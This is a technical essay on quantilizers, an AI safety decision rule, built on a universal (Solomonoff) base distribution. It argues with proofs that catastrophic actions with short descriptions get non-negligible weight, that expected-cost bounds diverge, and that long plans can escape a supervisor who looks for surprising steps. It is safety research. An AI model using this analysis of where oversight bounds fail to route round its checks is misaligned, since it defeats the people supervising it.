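# Quantilizers with a universal base distribution: the risk from catastrophic actions that are simple to describe

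## Quantilizers, description length and the universal distribution

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an artificial agent. It ranks actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top few per cent of a probability distribution over actions, which the agent's designers supply. The standard idealized agent instead takes the action with the highest expected utility. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. She wanted an agent that does useful work without pursuing its goal to extremes, where a badly stated goal leads to bad results.

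The universal distribution comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Roughly, a string's probability under this distribution halves with each additional bit in its shortest program. The distribution is a natural choice for someone who has no idea which actions are normal, but it has a serious drawback as the base of a quantilizer because it gives drastic actions with short descriptions a non-negligible probability.

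### How a quantilizer chooses

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a program tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function covers only profit, a maximizer has no reason to avoid a plan that happens to crash the market, and it will choose such a plan if it is the most profitable one.

A quantilizer needs an estimate of each action's expected utility, a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. An action here means one complete choice, such as a trading plan for a whole year. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that have a total weight of $q$ under $\gamma$, and draws one of them at random in proportion to $\gamma$. If the last action's full weight would push the total above $q$, only the part needed to reach $q$ counts.

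The example below applies the rule to five actions the trading program could take. The numbers are invented, and the 2% for causing a crash is unrealistically high to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Action | Expected profit | Weight under $\gamma$ | Chance with $q = 0.25$ | Chance with $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Trade on a careful forecast | 9 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
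| Buy an index fund | 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Buy bonds | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the cash | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer always causes the crash, while the 0.25-quantilizer causes it 8% of the time and the 0.1-quantilizer 20% of the time. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that imitation and optimization are the rule's two extremes. With $q = 1$ the agent reproduces $\gamma$, and as $q$ approaches zero it settles on the best action to which $\gamma$ gives any weight.

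### What the guarantee covers

Write $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks action $a$. The safety argument rests on one inequality:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Carey proves the inequality as a short lemma, using the ranking. Actions below the cut have probability zero. An action wholly above the cut has probability exactly $\gamma(a)/q$, because dividing by $q$ turns weights that add up to $q$ into probabilities that add up to 1. The action on the cut gets the remaining probability, which is at most $\gamma(a)/q$ because the actions down to and including this one have at least $q$ of the base's weight. In the table, the index fund is on the cut, and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60, below the 0.80 that the inequality allows.

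Two bounds follow at once. Let $C$ be the catastrophic set, meaning every action whose outcome counts as a catastrophe. Adding up the inequality over $C$ gives

$$Q(C) \le \frac{\gamma(C)}{q}$$

so the quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution would. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying the inequality by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

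$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The scheme is attractive because these bounds hold even if nobody knows the cost function. If a crash costs 1,000 units and the other four actions cost nothing, the expected cost is 20 for the base in the table, 80 for the 0.25-quantilizer and 200 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Both quantilizers reach their upper bounds exactly because the only costly action is also the highest ranked.

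The bound on a quantilizer's expected cost can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of harm through remote side effects and the other half do 100 units of good. The base then has an expected cost of zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer whose utility function happens to favour the harmful half has an expected cost of 100, so no multiple of the base's expected cost can bound it. MIRI reports that Taylor found a weakness of this kind, with quantilizers behaving poorly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. They also do poorly in repeated games, because an agent that quantilizes two choices separately can make a harmful pair of choices $1/q^2$ times as likely as the base would.

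Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility possible while keeping expected cost within $1/q$ times the base distribution's, whatever the cost function. To guarantee this bound, no action $a$ can have a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$, because otherwise a cost function that assigns a cost only to that action would violate it. The way to maximize expected utility under this cap is to raise the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces a quantilizer. An action with zero probability under $\gamma$ has a cap of zero, so the quantilizer never chooses it.

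Many algorithms mix imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two and then committing to the single best action. Carey points out that where there is a continuum of actions, each has zero probability under the demonstrations, and such a method has no lower limit on how badly it can perform. Carey also notes that the optimality result holds only when the part of the designer's values missing from the utility function can do unlimited damage but only limited good. If the missing part can do only limited damage, either plain imitation or plain optimization offers the better guarantee. If it can do unlimited damage and unlimited good, only imitation offers any guarantee.

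All of this depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma(C)$ is one in a trillion, a 0.01-quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most once in ten billion choices. If $\gamma(C)$ is one in a thousand, the same quantilizer may do so once in ten. MIRI acknowledges this dependence, which applies to all its examples of good behaviour. A quantilizer tasked with curing cancer is unlikely to lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease, to seize resources, or to hand its task to a maximizer (a familiar worry about agents that look only for a good enough action), provided that $\gamma$ makes each of these actions bizarre.

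*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the base distribution to a heap of apples. A random pick from a large heap with one rotten apple is very likely safe, even if the person picking can't vouch for any particular apple. The survey then asks where a trusted heap would come from. It also warns that the designer can adjust a setting in a way that will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

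A distribution modelled on human behaviour gives low probability to actions that people hardly ever take, while a universal distribution uses a very different standard and gives low probability to actions that take a long program to describe.

### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) contrast it with Claude Shannon's older theory, in which the information in a message depends on how often a known random source emits it. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for individual objects, so the length of an action's shortest description does not depend on how often anyone performs it.

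The version of $K$ that matters here puts a restriction on programs. The machine reads its program bit by bit and must work out for itself where the program ends, with no end marker to help. No valid program can then be the beginning of another: if 0110 is a program, no longer string that starts with 0110 is one. Programs of this kind are called prefix-free. The restriction costs little. According to Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, any string of $n$ bits has a complexity of at most

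$$K(x) \le n + 2\log_2 n + c$$

where the description consists of the string itself, copied out bit for bit, about $2\log_2 n$ bits that tell the machine where to stop, and a constant $c$ for the copying instruction.

A program that prints a string of 1,000 ones has to contain the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat, which might take 50 bits on some particular machine. By the inequality, a 1,000-bit record of fair coin tosses has a description of about 1,020 bits plus the constant, and it almost certainly has no much shorter one. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of this length but fewer than $2^{980}$ programs of under 980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a complexity below 980.

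The third string lies between them and adapts an example that Gács credits to Leonid Levin. Every second bit comes from the binary expansion of $\pi$ and the others come from coin tosses. A short program generates the digits of $\pi$, so describing the whole string takes only the 500 or so bits of the tosses, plus some overhead. Complexity in this sense measures the arbitrary part of an object, and the rest adds almost nothing, however elaborate it looks. Gács notes that pseudorandom sequences, which an algorithm produces and which pass many tests of randomness, have very low complexity. Running time does not affect complexity either, so a short program still counts as short if it runs for a million years.

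$K$ depends on the machine, that is, on the programming language, but the invariance theorem bounds this dependence. A universal machine can simulate any other machine given a fixed-length description of it, so its shortest program for a string is longer than the other machine's by at most the length of that description. Between two universal machines this holds in both directions, so their values of $K$ differ by at most a fixed number of bits, called the machine constant, which is the same for every string.

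The machine constant may matter a great deal for a single action, although it hardly matters for strings of unlimited length. A constant of 20 bits changes a weight of the form $2^{-K(x)}$ by a factor of about a million, and one of 100 bits by a factor of about $10^{30}$. The theorem does not guarantee that the constant is small, and for any given action someone could build a universal machine on which that action has a one-bit program. A claim that an action takes 50 bits to describe is therefore always relative to a machine, and choosing the machine is one way to change the prior.

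### The universal distribution

Feed a universal prefix-free machine with the results of fair coin tosses and see what it prints. The probability that it prints $x$ and halts is the universal distribution $m(x)$, in the reading that *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) offers. A program $p$ of $|p|$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and several programs may print the same string, so

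$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is the machine. Prefix-freeness is what makes this a sensible sum. Since no program is the beginning of another, a sequence of tosses can start with at most one of them. The probabilities belong to events that exclude one another, and their total cannot exceed 1.

The total is below 1 because some sequences of tosses start a computation that never halts. Grünwald and Vitányi handle such distributions by assigning the missing probability to an extra, undefined outcome. For a quantilizer, one could interpret that outcome as "no action" or scale up all the weights until they add to 1. Scaling raises every weight by the same factor, so it doesn't make any simple action less likely.

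A lower limit on $m(x)$ is immediate. The shortest program for $x$ is one of the terms in the sum, and it contributes $2^{-K(x)}$. All the other terms are positive, hence

$$m(x) \ge 2^{-K(x)}$$

The same reasoning works for any program. Writing down a 60-bit program for an action proves that the action's weight is at least $2^{-60}$, whether or not a shorter program exists.

The other direction is harder, and is the main content of the coding theorem, which Levin proved. As *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) puts it, a string with many descriptions also has a short one, so a string can't get a large weight from long programs alone. Suppose that $2^{10}$ different programs of 50 bits all print $x$. Together they contribute $2^{10} \times 2^{-50} = 2^{-40}$ to its weight, and by the theorem $x$ must have a program of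 about 40 bits, up to a constant that does not depend on $x$.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out the proof. Because the weights $m(x)$ add up to no more than 1, there is a prefix-free code in which the codeword for $x$ has about $-\log_2 m(x)$ bits. A single fixed decoder turns codewords back into strings. The decoder followed by a codeword is a program for $x$, so $K(x)$ exceeds $-\log_2 m(x)$ by at most a constant. The two directions together give

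$$c_1\,2^{-K(x)} \le m(x) \le c_2\,2^{-K(x)}$$

for constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that depend on the machine alone. Some writers, Gács among them, define $m(x)$ as $2^{-K(x)}$ outright, and the theorem is the reason why the choice of definition makes only a constant factor of difference.

A fair coin gives each of the 1,000-bit strings above the same probability, $2^{-1000}$, or about one in $10^{301}$. Under $m$, the typical record of coin tosses has a roughly similar but somewhat smaller weight, because its program also has to mark its own end. The string of a thousand ones has a weight of at least $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$.

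No algorithm computes $m(x)$, but an algorithm can approximate it from below. It runs every program on the machine, giving each a few steps in turn and adding new programs as it goes. Whenever a program $p$ halts with output $x$, the algorithm adds $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total. The total never falls, and in the limit it reaches $m(x)$. No general method can tell which of the programs still running will later halt and print $x$, so we can't know when to stop. The same process approximates $K(x)$ from above, since it may later find a shorter program that prints $x$.

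Bounding a quantilizer's risk requires an upper limit on $\gamma(C)$, to ensure that catastrophic actions are rare under the base distribution. This is a problem when the base is $m$, because we can compute increasingly accurate lower limits on an action's weight, but no procedure converges to the true value from above. Rescaling $m$ does not help. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* considers a related universal prior over infinite sequences and notes that normalizing it into a true probability distribution also makes it impossible to approximate from below.

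Sampling from $m$ is easier than computing it, because one can generate a program by tossing coins, run it, and wait for it to finish. A practical version would set a time limit and discard runs that exceed it. This changes the distribution somewhat, but a program that is both short and fast keeps its weight, or gains slightly after rescaling.

### Where a universal base would come from

The most direct reason to use $m$ as the base of a quantilizer is ignorance. A designer who cannot say which actions are normal may still believe that they follow some computable pattern, and there is a strong case that $m$ is the right prior for that belief. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that $m$ is called "universal" because it gives every object at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as any other distribution that a computer can approximate from below. This very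 wide class includes every named distribution with computable parameters.

Gács makes the case for $m$ as an "a priori probability" with two inequalities. Let $\mu$ be the unknown computable distribution from which actions really come, and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. Then for every action $x$

$$K(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) + c$$

so $2^{-K(x)}$ never falls below $\mu(x)$ by more than a factor fixed by the complexity of $\mu$. And the actions for which $2^{-K(x)}$ exceeds $\mu(x)$ by a factor of more than $2^k$ have a total probability under $\mu$ of less than $2^{-k}$. If $\mu$ is simple, the universal weight and the true probability are therefore close to each other for nearly everything that $\mu$ is likely to produce.

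This result is excellent for prediction but offers a quantilizer less than it seems to, because the dangerous actions are among the exceptions. If $\mu$ is a trusted process, it is very unlikely to produce catastrophic actions, and $m$ may exceed $\mu$ by any factor on actions that unlikely. For example, if $\mu$ is the fair coin, $m$ overstates the probability of the string of a thousand ones by a factor of at least $2^{950}$. A forecaster who scores predictions against what $\mu$ produces will almost never notice such exceptions, but a quantilizer searches the whole distribution for high utility and may well find one.

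A universal base can also result from learning. In practice, a designer who wants $\gamma$ to describe human behaviour has only samples of it. Carey trained quantilizers on 901 recorded runs of a simulated car task and 380 games of video pinball, and he names the lack of access to the base distribution itself as a source of error. A few hundred runs carry almost no information about an action whose true probability is one in a million, so the probability a predictor gives that action depends on the predictor's own bias. For a Bayesian imitator, which averages over all computable hypotheses about the people it copies, that bias is the universal prior. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities as data accumulate, but the prior still has a large influence early on and in situations unlike any in the data. Neural networks may have a similar bias. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t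 do* (2024) cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever that they generalize well because they approximate a bias towards short programs, and reports an experiment in which a large language model did not rule out simple behaviours.

Finally, the base may be universal because the actions are themselves programs, even if nobody prefers simplicity. Suppose an agent acts by sending bits to a computer, and its designer picks a base in which every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This distribution is uniform over inputs. If the computer ignores whatever follows the end of a program, the distribution over what it then does is $m$, because $m$ is defined as the output distribution of a machine that runs on coin tosses. On real computers, most random text is not valid code, and an agent with a body would first have to reach the keyboard. These obstacles add bits, but they add about the same number for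 every program, so they act like a machine constant. Under a uniform distribution over 1,000-bit inputs, each individual input has a probability of $2^{-1000}$, but a behaviour that a 50-bit program produces has a probability of at least $2^{-50}$, because the other 950 bits can be anything.

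## How much weight simple actions, long plans and extreme costs receive

Suppose every action is a string of 1,000 bits, and one catastrophic action has a shortest description of 100 bits. A uniform distribution over the strings gives this action a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The distribution $m$ gives it a weight of at least $2^{-100}$ (about $10^{-30}$), which is $2^{900}$ times as large.

A weight of $10^{-30}$ is still far too small to worry about, even if a quantilizer multiplies it by 100. The important difference is that the uniform distribution gives no action a weight above $2^{-1000}$, however simple, while $m$ gives an action with a 20-bit description a weight of at least about one in a million.

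Very few actions get extra weight for being simple, because there are few short programs. At most one in $2^{900}$ of the 1,000-bit strings has a complexity of 100 bits or less.

The distribution $m$ also covers strings of every other length. If the agent can only use strings of $n$ bits, the designer has to discard the rest and rescale, using the formula that Grünwald and Vitányi give for conditioning on length:

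$$m_n(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sum_{|y|=n} m(y)}$$

The sum in the denominator equals $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor, because producing some string of length $n$ is about as hard as producing the number $n$. Rescaling therefore raises the weight of a simple action from about $2^{-K(x)}$ to about $2^{-(K(x)-K(n))}$. If the number 1,000 takes 15 bits to describe, the weight of the action in the example rises from $2^{-100}$ to about $2^{-85}$. Every program for a 1,000-bit string has to specify the string's length, and rescaling removes the penalty for those bits.

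A typical $n$-bit string has a complexity of about $n + K(n)$, so after rescaling its weight is close to $2^{-n}$, as under the uniform distribution. Restricted to one length, $m$ gives almost all actions about the same weight as a uniform base would, and gives much more weight to the few that are simple.

### Sets of catastrophic actions

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the total weight of the catastrophic set $C$. Let $K(C)$ be the length of the shortest program that lists the members of $C$. Adding an instruction to stop at the first member and print it makes a program for a single catastrophic action. If that instruction takes $c$ bits, then

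$$m(C) \ge 2^{-(K(C)+c)}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the machine, not on $C$. A program that can check whether an action is catastrophic doesn't need a list of such actions, because it can go through all strings in order and print the first one that passes. If the check consists of a simulator and a threshold for harm, $K(C)$ is at most the length of those two plus a constant. The bound doesn't depend on how many members $C$ has. A program that prints the tenth or the millionth member needs extra bits to specify that number, and all these longer programs together raise the bound by at most a constant factor.

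The bound is useless for a set that is complicated to define. If defining what counts as a catastrophe takes a million bits, the bound guarantees a weight of only about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, although the actual weight may be much larger. For example, a random half of all 1,000-bit strings has an enormous description, yet it probably contains many of the simplest strings, which carry the most weight.

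### Whether a heavy set must have a simple member

Even if every catastrophic action has a long description, $C$ is not necessarily light, because many tiny weights can add up. Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin (2012), in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory*, give the standard counterexample, the set of all $n$-bit strings whose complexity is close to $n$ or higher. With $n = 1{,}000$, each member has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$ or less, but together they have a large share of the weight that $m$ gives to 1,000-bit strings. If describing the number 1,000 takes 15 bits, their total weight is on the order of one in 30,000.

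Such sets turn out to be very peculiar, as Epstein and Levin showed in *Sets Have Simple Members* (2011). Write $H$ for the halting sequence, the infinite record of which programs eventually stop. For a finite set $D$, let $I(D:H)$ be the number of bits by which access to $H$ would shorten the description of $D$. Then, leaving out logarithmic terms,

$$\min_{x \in D} K(x) \;\lesssim\; -\log_2 m(D) + I(D:H)$$

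A set of weight $2^{-20}$ that contains almost no information about which programs halt must therefore have a member with a description of roughly 20 bits. This does not apply to the counterexample, the set of strings that have no short program, because identifying those strings requires knowing what every short program prints, and hence which short programs halt.

The proof draws $20 \times 2^{20}$ strings (about 21 million) at random from $m$. The chance that all of them miss a given set of weight $2^{-20}$ is at most $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. So for any given simple distribution over such sets, some fixed list of this size must include a member of nearly every set drawn from it. Any string on the list can then be described briefly by its position, which takes about 25 bits, plus the recipe for the list.

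The difficulty is that $m$ can only be approximated from below, so the list has to be drawn up while the weights are still rising. Muchnik and colleagues treat this as a game. Alice raises the weights of strings little by little, and Bob marks strings. He must have marked a member of nearly every set by the time its weight reaches $2^{-k}$, and he may mark only a limited number. Bob can mark each string with a probability proportional to the latest increase in its weight, which gives him some chance of winning against any play by Alice. She therefore has no winning strategy, and in a finite game where both players see everything, this means that Bob has one. If a set's total weight exceeds $2^{-k}$, the argument gives it a member $x$ with

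$$K(x) \le k + K(k) + \log_2 K(k) + \alpha + O(\log \beta) + O(1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the complexity of some probability distribution over sets, and $\beta$ measures how atypical the set is as a draw from that distribution. Both are small for a set that an ordinary random process could have produced, even if the set contains a lot of arbitrary detail.

The result extends to distributions other than $m$. *The EL Theorem* (2019) has a version for simpler distributions, and *Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) proves one for any distribution that an algorithm can approximate from below, including the uniform distribution. If one in a million 1,000-bit actions is catastrophic, then unless the catastrophic set is exotic in the sense above, it contains an action that takes little more than 20 bits to describe, apart from the overhead. The uniform base gives that action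 weight $2^{-1000}$, while a universal base makes it one of the most likely members of $C$.

Epstein and Levin came to the question from the theory of inference. Occam's razor recommends the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, but they worried that the complicated hypotheses might together be far more probable. Their paper and Levin's *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (2014) both conclude that this happens only for sets that nothing can generate. Epstein and Levin treat the claim that nothing can generate such sets as a version of the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that no physical process computes what a computer cannot, rather than as a theorem about the physical world.

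A realistic catastrophic set $C$ may be hard to describe because harm depends on arbitrary facts about banks, pathogens or power grids, but there is no reason to think that those facts encode the answers to halting problems. The case is harder when the actions are programs and $C$ contains every program that eventually does something terrible, because deciding whether a program belongs to $C$ is then a halting problem. The direct bound still covers this case, because a short program can run all candidates in parallel and print the first one that does the terrible thing, which gives $C$ a simple member.

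For an ordinary set $C$ of catastrophic actions, $m(C)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where $x$ is the simplest action in $C$. This approximation omits logarithmic terms and constants that could easily total 10 bits. For a 20-bit description, 10 bits is the difference between a risk of one in a million and one in a thousand.

The search through all 1,000-bit strings may take $2^{1000}$ steps. This running time doesn't affect $K$, but it matters to anyone who samples with a time limit. Epstein and Levin remark that results of this kind usually extend easily to programs with limited memory, but often not to programs with limited time.

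### Long plans

A catastrophic plan with many unusual steps can still receive a relatively large weight under $m$ if a short program prints it. Suppose a plan has 50 unusual steps, and a different base distribution gives each step an independent probability of 1/10. Under that distribution, the whole plan has a weight of $10^{-50}$, or about $2^{-166}$. If a 60-bit program prints the same plan, its weight under $m$ is at least $2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$, which is larger by a factor of nearly $10^{32}$.

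Under independence, each step adds about 3.3 bits to the plan's description and so divides its weight by 10, which gives a plan of a million steps a weight of $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Under $m$, the description needs only the rule that generates the steps and the number of steps. Writing a number $n$ in a form that marks its own end takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so extending the plan from 50 steps to a million adds fewer than 40 bits, plus a constant, if the same rule generates the additional steps.

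A long plan has a short description only if its steps follow a pattern. If the 50 steps are unrelated choices from ten options each, almost any such plan takes at least about 166 bits to describe, and $m$ gives it no more weight than choosing each step independently at random would, apart from a constant factor. Other plans follow a rule with some exceptions. Suppose 5 of the 50 steps depart from the 60-bit rule. Specifying which five takes about 21 bits, and specifying what happens at each takes about 16 more. With a few bits of overhead, the plan has a description of about 100 bits, so it is still far more likely than $2^{-166}$.

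When a short program prints a long plan, few of the plan's steps are improbable given the steps before them. Suppose a 60-bit program prints a plan of 1,000 steps, and the agent draws a complete plan from $m$. The probabilities of the steps, each given the steps before it, have a product of at least $2^{-60}$, so at most 60 of them can be below one half. A supervisor who looks for steps that are surprising in context would therefore find few, and they could all come at the start.

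Length alone therefore does not make a plan improbable under a universal base. The same can be true of other bases, since a person who has taken nine steps of an unusual plan is quite likely to take the tenth. The argument that a long plan is improbable because it requires many unlikely steps assumes that the steps are close to independent, and a designer would have to justify that assumption for the distribution used.

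### Costs without an upper limit

So far, we have treated each action as either catastrophic or not. The quantilizer also guarantees that its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base's expected cost. When the base is $m$, this guarantee sets no finite limit for any cost function that is computable and unbounded, because the base's expected cost is infinite.

To prove this, let $c$ be a computable cost that is never negative and has no upper limit over an infinite set of actions. For each whole number $n \ge 1$, let $a_n$ be the first action, in the usual order of strings, that costs at least $4^n$. There always is one, since $c$ has no upper limit. A program that prints $a_n$ needs the code for $c$, a search loop and the number $n$. The code and the loop have a fixed length, so for some constant $d$

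$$K(a_n) \le 2\log_2 n + d \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad m(a_n) \ge \frac{2^{-d}}{n^2}$$

No cost is negative, so the expected cost is at least what any one action contributes:

$$\mathbb{E}_m[c] \;\ge\; m(a_n)\,c(a_n) \;\ge\; \frac{4^n}{2^d\,n^2}$$

This holds for every $n$, and the right-hand side grows without limit. The expected cost is therefore infinite. (If costs are real numbers that a program can only approximate, the search should look for the first action whose cost provably exceeds $4^n$, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

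The table shows how this works when $d$ is 100 bits.

| $n$ | Cost of $a_n$, at least | Weight of $a_n$, at least | Contribution to expected cost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-34}$ | 0.0004 |
| 60 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-34}$ | 290 |
| 100 | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-35}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ |

Between the first row and the last, the cost rises by a factor of $10^{30}$ while the guaranteed weight falls by a factor of four.

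A slowly growing cost function gives no protection. If an action's cost is the logarithm of its length, the first action to cost $4^n$ is extremely long, but a program that searches for it still needs only about $2\log_2 n + d$ bits. Many other base distributions behave better. For example, if the base picks a length $L$ with probability $2^{-L}$ and then fills the string with coin tosses, and cost equals length, the expected cost is 2. Under the universal distribution $m$, the expected cost is infinite because the weight of very long strings shrinks too slowly.

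De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a closely related theorem about an agent that doesn't know which function from inputs to outputs describes its environment. The agent gives some probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen. The theorem requires only that these probabilities have a positive computable lower bound, so it covers many priors besides the universal one. If the utility of outputs is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input fails to converge. The proof uses a function similar to the busy beaver function, which gives the largest output that any of the first $x$ programs produces. This function repeatedly exceeds every computable function, including the rate at which the probabilities shrink, so infinitely many terms of the sum have size at least 1.

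De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility is a computable function of what the agent perceives and is unbounded above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent has no way to choose between policies.

De Blanc's prior is over environments, while a quantilizer's base distribution is over actions, and a quantilizer may use both. It ranks actions by their expected utilities. If it calculates these with a universal prior and an unbounded utility function, De Blanc's theorem applies and it cannot rank the actions. The divergence of expected cost is a separate failure that remains even when the agent knows its environment perfectly.

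De Blanc suggests a bounded utility function as the simplest remedy. This works for ranking actions, because the designer chooses the utility function. But the cost function stands for harm that nobody has written down, so the designer can't choose to bound it and has to argue that real harm has a limit.

He also suggests an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives, which he says has a finite expected value although it is unbounded. The corresponding cost, $c(x) = K(x)$, still has an infinite expected value when $m$ is the base distribution over actions. A fixed share of the weight on $n$-bit strings belongs to strings with a complexity close to $n$ or higher, so the expected complexity is at least a fixed fraction of the expected length, which is infinite. A cost escapes the proof only if it grows so slowly that no unbounded computable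 function stays below it, and it is hard to see why real harm would grow that slowly.

### The missing probability

The probability missing from $m$ belongs to programs that never halt. An expected value depends on what one assumes about this missing probability, so the infinity could be an artefact of that assumption.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the same missing probability in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that maximizes expected reward with a universal prior over environments. A common interpretation is that the missing probability is literally the chance that the agent dies. They argue that treating it as complete ignorance about what happens next is equally natural, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death.

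How an agent values the steps missing after an interaction ends can change what it does. In one example, a safe action earns a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky action earns 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. The first step has a weight of 1/2, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the missing steps pay nothing. If the agent instead assumes that they would have paid the lowest available reward, which is 1, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes better than the safe one.

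Under the ignorance interpretation, $m$ stands for the family of probability distributions that give every set at least as much probability as $m$ does. Let $\ell$ be the missing probability. The expected cost under a quantilizer's base then ranges from its value when all of $\ell$ falls on the lowest-cost action to its value when all of $\ell$ falls on the highest-cost action. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate utility with the Choquet integral, a form of expectation for non-additive probabilities. For bounded utilities, it gives the lowest expected utility in the family. For costs, the cautious choice is the highest expected cost in the family.

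If costs have no upper limit, the expected cost is infinite even under the most favourable assumption about the missing probability, because the sum of $m(a)\,c(a)$ over the ordinary actions is already infinite. Rescaling $m$ so that its weights add up to 1 multiplies that sum by a constant greater than 1, so it stays infinite.

### Costs with a ceiling

If no action can cost more than $B$, the expected cost under $m$ is at most $B$, so the quantilizer's guarantee gives a finite bound. That bound is informative only if the expected cost under $m$ is below $qB$, since no agent can exceed $B$ anyway.

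With a ceiling, an algorithm can also calculate an upper limit on $m(C)$. It runs more and more programs and adds up the weight of every action that turns out to be harmless. The remaining weight is the upper limit, which falls as the calculation goes on but never below $m(C) + \ell$, because programs that run forever can never be counted as harmless. Multiplying this limit by $B$ and adding $B$ times the weight of any smaller harms gives an upper limit on expected cost. On a machine where half of all coin-toss sequences never lead to an output, the limit on $m(C)$ stays above one half, which is too high to be useful for a quantilizer with a small $q$.

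Restricting the agent to strings of a fixed length caps the possible cost, because a finite set of actions has a worst member. However, that action can be easy to describe. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) points out that one can specify any element of a set by describing the set, a function that orders it and the element's rank. The worst 1,000-bit action under a cost function has rank 1, so its description needs only the number 1,000, the cost function and a constant. If that description takes 115 bits, the expected cost under the universal distribution is at least $2^{-115}$ times the highest possible cost. For a highest cost of $2^{200}$ units, that is at least $2^{85}$ units. Under the uniform distribution, the same action would contribute $2^{-800}$ units.

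If the designer sets a ceiling by treating everything worse than $B$ as if it cost exactly $B$, the expected cost mostly reflects the choice of $B$. By the argument above, the expected cost with a ceiling of $4^n$ is at least $4^n/(2^d n^2)$, which grows almost in proportion to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from $2^{200}$ to $2^{220}$, a factor of about a million, raises this lower bound by a factor of about 870,000.

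The bound on the probability of a catastrophe, $Q(C) \le m(C)/q$, doesn't require such a choice. It is the expected-cost bound for a cost of 1 on every action in $C$ and 0 on all others. It holds even if the real costs are unbounded, but it treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

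## Which catastrophic actions have short descriptions

An ordinary catastrophic set has about the same weight under $m$ as its simplest member, so the risk depends on how short that member's description is. $K$ measures the length of the shortest description of the action itself, meaning the exact string of orders, keystrokes or motor commands that would bring about the catastrophe. That string may be long and have no short description, even if the outcome is easy to describe. For example, the phrase "crash the market" has 16 characters, or 128 bits in a standard text encoding, but it doesn't specify the orders that would cause the crash.

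### Outcomes and actions

Suppose a vault opens only for one code of 1,000 random bits. "Open the vault" is a short phrase, but the only action that opens the vault is the code itself, which almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The code's weight under $m$ is then close to $2^{-1000}$, so a universal base makes it hardly more likely than a uniform base does.

Let $w$ be a computable function that gives the outcome of each action. A program for an action $a$, followed by a program for $w$, is a program for the outcome, hence

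$$K(w(a)) \le K(a) + K(w) + c$$

This is a case of a general rule. Applying a fixed computable function to a string adds at most a constant to its complexity, as Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*. (Shen's results are for programs without the prefix-free restriction, which changes the lengths only by logarithmic terms.) A simple action in a simple world therefore has a simple outcome. A program that recovers an action from an outcome has to search for an action that $w$ maps to that outcome, so its length includes the bits of $w$. In the vault example, $w$ contains the code.

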